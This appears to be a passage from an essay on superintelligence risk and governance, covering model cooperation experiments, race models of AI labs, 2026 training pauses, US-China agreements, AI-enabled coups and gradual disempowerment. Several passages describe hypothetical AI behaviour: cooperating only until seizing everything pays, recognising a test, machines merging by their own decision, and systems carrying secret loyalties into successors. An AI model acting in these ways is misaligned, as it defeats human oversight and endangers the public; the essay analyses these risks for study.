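No player in these experiments could become strong enough to ignore the others. An o1 model that kept its points gained 50 in a round, but it couldn't seize the other players' points, remove them from the game or change the rules. Results from such evenly matched players can't show how a machine that no longer needs people would behave.

The differences in ability were also small. High- and low-scoring students could all understand the same instructions and discuss the game afterwards. Even the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 is modest compared with the gap between people and a machine after many generations of self-improvement. A trend measured over such a narrow range could flatten or reverse long before agents became superintelligent.

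The best evidence that intelligence helps cooperation also comes from groups of similar ability. Proto and his colleagues found that higher-scoring students learned to cooperate with one another. If that extends to machines at all, it suggests that superintelligences might cooperate well among themselves, which would help people only if the machines included people in that cooperation.

Researchers could study unequal power more directly with today's models. They could give one player the option to seize everything, gradually raise its chance of success from low to nearly certain, and see when it stops cooperating. A model that cooperated only to avoid retaliation should stop at about the point where seizing everything became profitable. One that kept cooperating might be more reliably cooperative, or it might have recognised that it was being tested.

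## Rivalry between people, and who would hold control

People who build powerful machines are in much the same position as the players in these games. If a company spends three extra months testing its machine, only that company is delayed, but everyone shares the added safety. A rival that skips the tests benefits from that safety without the delay and may also get ahead. Human control could therefore fail even if engineers know how to achieve it, because the builders may not cooperate long enough to do the work.

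### Haste, inevitability and giving up research

In the 1960s, Good believed that people needed to build a superintelligent machine soon. The filmmaker James Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* explains that Good saw humanity surrounded by problems such as the nuclear arms race and pollution, and thought only better thinking could solve them. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In an autobiography written for a computing award, he suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1960s argument should be "extinction". He called people lemmings and thought international competition would keep them from stopping a machine takeover.

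Vinge argued similarly in 1993 that progress would continue even if every government understood and feared the danger, because each advance in automation brings a large economic, military or even artistic advantage. He thought a ban would only ensure that someone else made the advance first.

Vinge's argument is a good one against a ban by one country. But a ban that covers everyone is a repeated game, in which the benefit of cheating depends on how soon the others would notice and what they could do about it. His argument also doesn't establish when the machine will be built. Even if somebody will certainly build it one day, people may still be able to choose whether to spend two years or twenty learning how to control it first.

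Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted people to give up some research. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay in Wired, he compared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics with nuclear weapons, which take rare materials and large plants to build. He feared that small groups could do comparable harm with the newer technologies using little more than knowledge, especially if what they made could copy itself. He took some hope from the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons.

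The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that giving up whole fields would deprive people of cures and wealth. He also thought that only a totalitarian government could enforce this, and that the least scrupulous people would continue the work in secret. He accepted narrower limits, such as a ban on machines that can reproduce in the wild, and wanted much more spending on defences.

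The history of biological weapons supports both men. Most countries did give them up, but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran an enormous secret programme. Inspectors would find the most advanced AI projects easier to spot than a germ laboratory, because these projects need huge data centres and chips that very few factories make. That advantage shrinks as software improves. If the computing power needed to reach a given standard keeps halving every eight months, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 550 in five years. A limit on hardware would therefore have to keep getting stricter.

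### What a year's delay is worth

Good's original claim depends on how the machine's danger compares with the dangers it would remove. Let p be the chance that a machine built now would destroy humanity, and let b be the chance that something else will do so during a year of waiting. Suppose that a year's delay would lower p by d, and that a safe machine would end all the other dangers at once. The chance of survival is then:

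- 1 − p if people build now
- (1 − b)(1 − p + d) if they build in a year

Waiting is better when d is greater than b(1 − p)/(1 − b), which is a little less than b when b is small. So on survival alone, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from the machine by more than the year's risk from everything else.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about 10%. His figures for everything else add up to about 9%, or a little under 0.1% a year. If p is 10%, a year's delay is worth it if it brings p down to 9.9%. Someone who thought in 1966 that nuclear war had a 1% chance each year of ending humanity would have needed the delay to bring p down to about 9.1%. Good's hurry was more reasonable then than it would be now, though few experts thought that even a full nuclear war would kill everyone.

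The calculation also makes haste look better than it is, because a safe machine might not end the other dangers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect explosive technological progress to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, since it would bring new weapons as well as other new technologies.

Delay is harder to justify once the lost benefits are counted. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If a safe machine would quickly end disease and ageing, then for people alive today, a year's delay is almost as bad as an extra 0.75% risk of death. The delay would be worthwhile only if it cut a 10% risk from the machine to below about 9.2%. That is still a modest requirement if researchers learn much in a year.

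Counting future generations reverses the result. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if future people count equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, because starting earlier adds little to a very long future. Much of the disagreement about how fast to proceed is therefore about whose lives to count.

None of this supports waiting forever. Researchers would probably learn the most in the first years of delay, and at some point the losses from waiting another year would outweigh the reduction in risk. Delay also helps only if someone uses the time well and rivals don't carry on building. If rivals do carry on, a cautious builder's delay may only change who builds the machine.

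### The race model

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out how rivalry affects caution in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful machine:

1. Each team has a skill c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. If the team wins, s is the chance that its machine causes no disaster.
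3. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
4. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

The number e measures hostility. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, and that every team chooses the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth es to it, so it gains esx/μ. But it wins anyway with probability 1/n, and its machine is now less safe, which costs it x/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

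s = μ/(ne)

so teams settle on that level, or on full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more hostility both make the winner less careful. A larger μ makes it more careful, because skill then decides the race and skimping on safety gains little.

If every team knows everyone's skill, the leader's caution depends on its lead. If it is 0.2 ahead and e is 0.5, it can choose a safety of 0.4. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2. Losing to a machine with a safety of 0.4 is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the runner-up doesn't try to overtake. If the leader chose any more safety, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own safety enough to win.

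The table gives the risk of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Nobody knows the real value of μ or e, so the percentages aren't forecasts, but they are still worth comparing. Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised that information makes the race more dangerous. In their model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's skill, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts back on safety. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own skill or everyone's depends on μ. With two teams, a hostility of 0.5 and a μ of 4, the risk is 0% when teams know nobody's skill, 5%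 when they know only their own, and 12% when they know everyone's.

Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. When hostility is only 0.1 and each team knows only its own skill, a third team lowers the risk from about 39% to 37.5%. The best of three teams tends to be more skilled than the best of two, so it can be more cautious.

The model leaves out most of what people might do about the problem. The teams choose once, the first to finish takes everything, and nobody can make an agreement, inspect a rival or pass a law.

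### Calls to slow down, and the pauses of 2026

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, made the broadest call for a halt. In a one-sentence statement, it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, along with tens of thousands of others. In the race model, the prohibition would bind every team, so no team would lose its place by being careful.

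Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued instead for slowing down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, joint action by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace, and coordination with China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

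OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security. The company later said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that anyone who stole the model would need. He added that no incident had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he will extend it if safety work hasn't progressed enough by January.

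Amodei called six weeks substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the model, a company's lead gives it time to be cautious. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. American companies that slowed down together could therefore delay far longer than any of them could alone.

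techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can confirm that the pause took place, because nobody else saw the original date or will see the day training starts. It also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, before its shares went on sale. Since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the blog accepts that the company did move something. But a rival deciding whether to slow down as well needs better evidence than that.

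In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. According to techtrenches.dev, the speed limit would make each company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which doesn't apply to safety research.

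A compulsory 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year. Ord showed that growth in an intelligence explosion can't become vertical if the time between generations never falls below some minimum. Growth could still be very fast if each generation brought a large improvement. Anthropic's voluntary version also lets the company decide which research counts as safety work, and much of the work that makes a model more reliable makes it more capable too.

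Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He hopes that if a leading company is careful, others will follow its example. Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practices. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a leading company also draws others into the race to superintelligence. He thinks this harm outweighs the benefit because even the best current safety practices are, in his view, badly inadequate.

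OpenAI published a proposal on the same day. The company complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. It suggested basing shared limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next word is about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI has begun to publish its own figures.

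The race model doesn't settle whether publishing perplexity would make the race safer. Each company already knows roughly how strong it is, so publication would mainly tell it about its rivals. In the table, where μ is 1, that lowers the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged, but in the example where μ is 4, it raises the risk from 5% to 12%. OpenAI says it lacks a different kind of information, about rivals' safety, which would be useful if companies could make agreements. A company could then promise to slow down if the others do, and check that they have. A common limit needs both kinds of information, since nobody can enforce it without knowing who has reached it. Another drawback of perplexity is that it mainly reflects the first stage of training, and later training can add a great deal of ability without lowering it.

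The companies have behaved somewhat better than the model's purely competitive teams. They paused publicly, and OpenAI also shelved a planned release, GPT-6.1 Astra. But the pauses have lasted only weeks, which is shorter than a typical lead, and each company decided for itself when it was ready to resume.

### What governments have agreed

Governments could turn such pauses into rules. The main result in the United States so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026. Amodei notes that it advocates industry-wide steps similar to his evaluators, but it is voluntary.

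The United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents that same month. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the US version refers to "SI", for super intelligence, and the Chinese version to AI. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

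Bessent later said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

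These agreements resemble the hotline that Washington and Moscow installed in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can stop an accident from becoming a war, but it didn't slow the nuclear arms race. The new agreements don't limit how quickly either country develops AI either. Washington still restricts China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The talks could still help if they make each government less afraid of the other's success, since lower hostility makes every team in the race model more careful.

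### If a few people held control

If the builders take enough care and the machine does what its controllers want, it matters a great deal who those controllers are. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good recommended that there eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He expected that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and "decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He thought this might lead to world government.

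A single machine would end the race, but Good's route to it is alarming. Two machines would merge by their own decision, which Brin's rival machines are supposed never to do, and it isn't clear that either government could undo the merger. Deliberately giving one machine to the United Nations would be safer but politically harder. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under a UN authority, and the plan failed because the Soviet Union wouldn't accept inspections while America still had its bombs. Whoever ran a UN authority that controlled the machine would also have more power than any government in history, and nobody outside the authority could force them to give it up.

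Vinge worried about a different group, people who used computers to amplify their own intelligence. He thought they would form "a rather sinister elite", because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly. He suggested that a machine built from scratch might turn out more benign. Human control isn't good in itself, but a machine without our evolutionary history could lack our sympathy as well as our aggression.

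Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed account of how a small group might take over, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a country today needs many other people to go along with it. In August 1991, for example, the attempted coup in Moscow collapsed after soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament. Machines that could replace soldiers and officials would remove this check. Davidson and his colleagues describe three dangers:

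- A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with machines that are openly loyal to him.
- Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. If those systems helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and it might end up in machines that other institutions, including the army, had bought.
- A few people could have sole use of systems that are exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

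An intelligence explosion would make the last of these much worse. A project's most capable systems might be far ahead of anything the public had seen, and only a handful of people would be able to use them.

Davidson and his colleagues want companies to build machines that refuse to help with coups, to have outsiders check the machines for secret loyalties, and to share powerful systems among several institutions. A machine can refuse an order and still accept correction, such as letting people switch it off. But whoever can retrain the machine can also train the refusal out of it, so no one person should be able to retrain it alone, just as launching a nuclear missile usually takes two officers.

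Dividing control among several projects protects people from a tyrant, but it may mean more teams in the race and more opportunities for theft and terrorism. A government that let one closely supervised project do all the dangerous work would reduce those risks but increase the risk of tyranny. Several institutions could share control of a single project, which would avoid some of both dangers if none of them could act without the others.

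### Losing influence without a seizure of power

People could also lose control without any coup or any machine that disobeys. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they can't run without people. Employers need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines take over these roles, the process could go roughly like this:

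1. Companies replace workers with cheaper machines, and most people's share of income falls.
2. Governments get most of their revenue from companies that run machines, and need citizens less.
3. Machines produce most of what people read and watch, so public opinion becomes a weaker check on companies and governments.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and culture, which makes each of the earlier changes harder to reverse.

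Each decision to hand control to machines may be sensible for whoever makes it. A company that keeps slower human managers loses business, and a country that insists on human officers may lose a war. People in general could lose their influence even if every machine were perfectly loyal to its owner. If institutions handed over 5% of the remaining human decisions each year, people would keep about 36% of their decisions after 20 years but less than 8% after 50. In an intelligence explosion, the same change might take five years instead of 50.

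States that live on oil revenue are the nearest existing example. Governments that can fund themselves without taxing their citizens have often been less attentive to them. But Norway was already a firmly established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Good institutions can apparently survive the loss of one reason for having them, at least when they are already established. Norway's government still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers, however, so it hasn't faced the full problem.

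Property and votes would also give people some protection, as they do for retired people today. But capital is much less evenly shared than wages, so most people would have little of it to rely on. Voters might also depend on machines to understand what they were voting on.

Several people who build these systems now take this danger seriously. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, wrote in November that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that he found it hard to imagine keeping control of something a thousand times more capable than humans. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit, their reasoning is that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. The limits could rise as safety measures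 and people's own abilities improved. In *AI #196*, thezvi asks whether people should build such machines at all if they can't avoid handing them power.

A limit of this kind is probably the most direct answer to gradual disempowerment, because people would still understand enough to take part in decisions. But while the limit held, people would give up most of the potential benefits of an intelligence explosion. It would also be hard to maintain, since a country or company that slightly exceeded it could gain an advantage over all the others.

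### What alignment would leave unsettled

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the common view that the outcome depends only on aligning AI, and that aligned AI would solve the remaining problems. They think automated research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. The benefits could include many more years of healthy life, a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy, and better tools for governing and cooperating.

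To show why this would still be hard to manage, they imagine the last century's events happening ten times faster. The first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy later wrote that if the administration had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have taken a much riskier course. Technology would speed up, but people would still think and hold elections at the same pace.

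Aligned machines couldn't settle some of the decisions, because people disagree about what they want. For example, if some machines can suffer, people will have to decide what they owe those machines. If every copy of a machine had a vote, the machine that copied itself fastest would control elections, but giving machines no protection might permit cruelty on an enormous scale. People would also have to divide up resources in space, where whoever arrived first with better technology could dominate everyone else without attacking them.

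Mistakes could also last much longer than they do now. Dictators die and their followers change their minds, but a government could copy its machines' loyalties unchanged indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this value lock-in. Well-meaning people could also lock in moral mistakes they hadn't yet noticed.

Aligned machines could help with many of these problems, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to. Machines might negotiate for rivals who don't trust each other, by examining both sides' secrets, reporting only the agreed terms and deleting the rest. But some problems will arise before such machines exist, and people can solve others only in advance. For example, suppose two countries each think they have an even chance of ending up with everything, worth 100, and that racing for it carries a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The race is then worth 40 to each,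 and an equal split is worth 50, so both should prefer to share. Once one country has won, it would lose 50 by sharing, so the two need to agree before then.

The two countries would still need a way to hold the eventual winner to the bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machines could one day enforce treaties, including limits on each side's automated army. They also warn that such a treaty could stay in force indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it.
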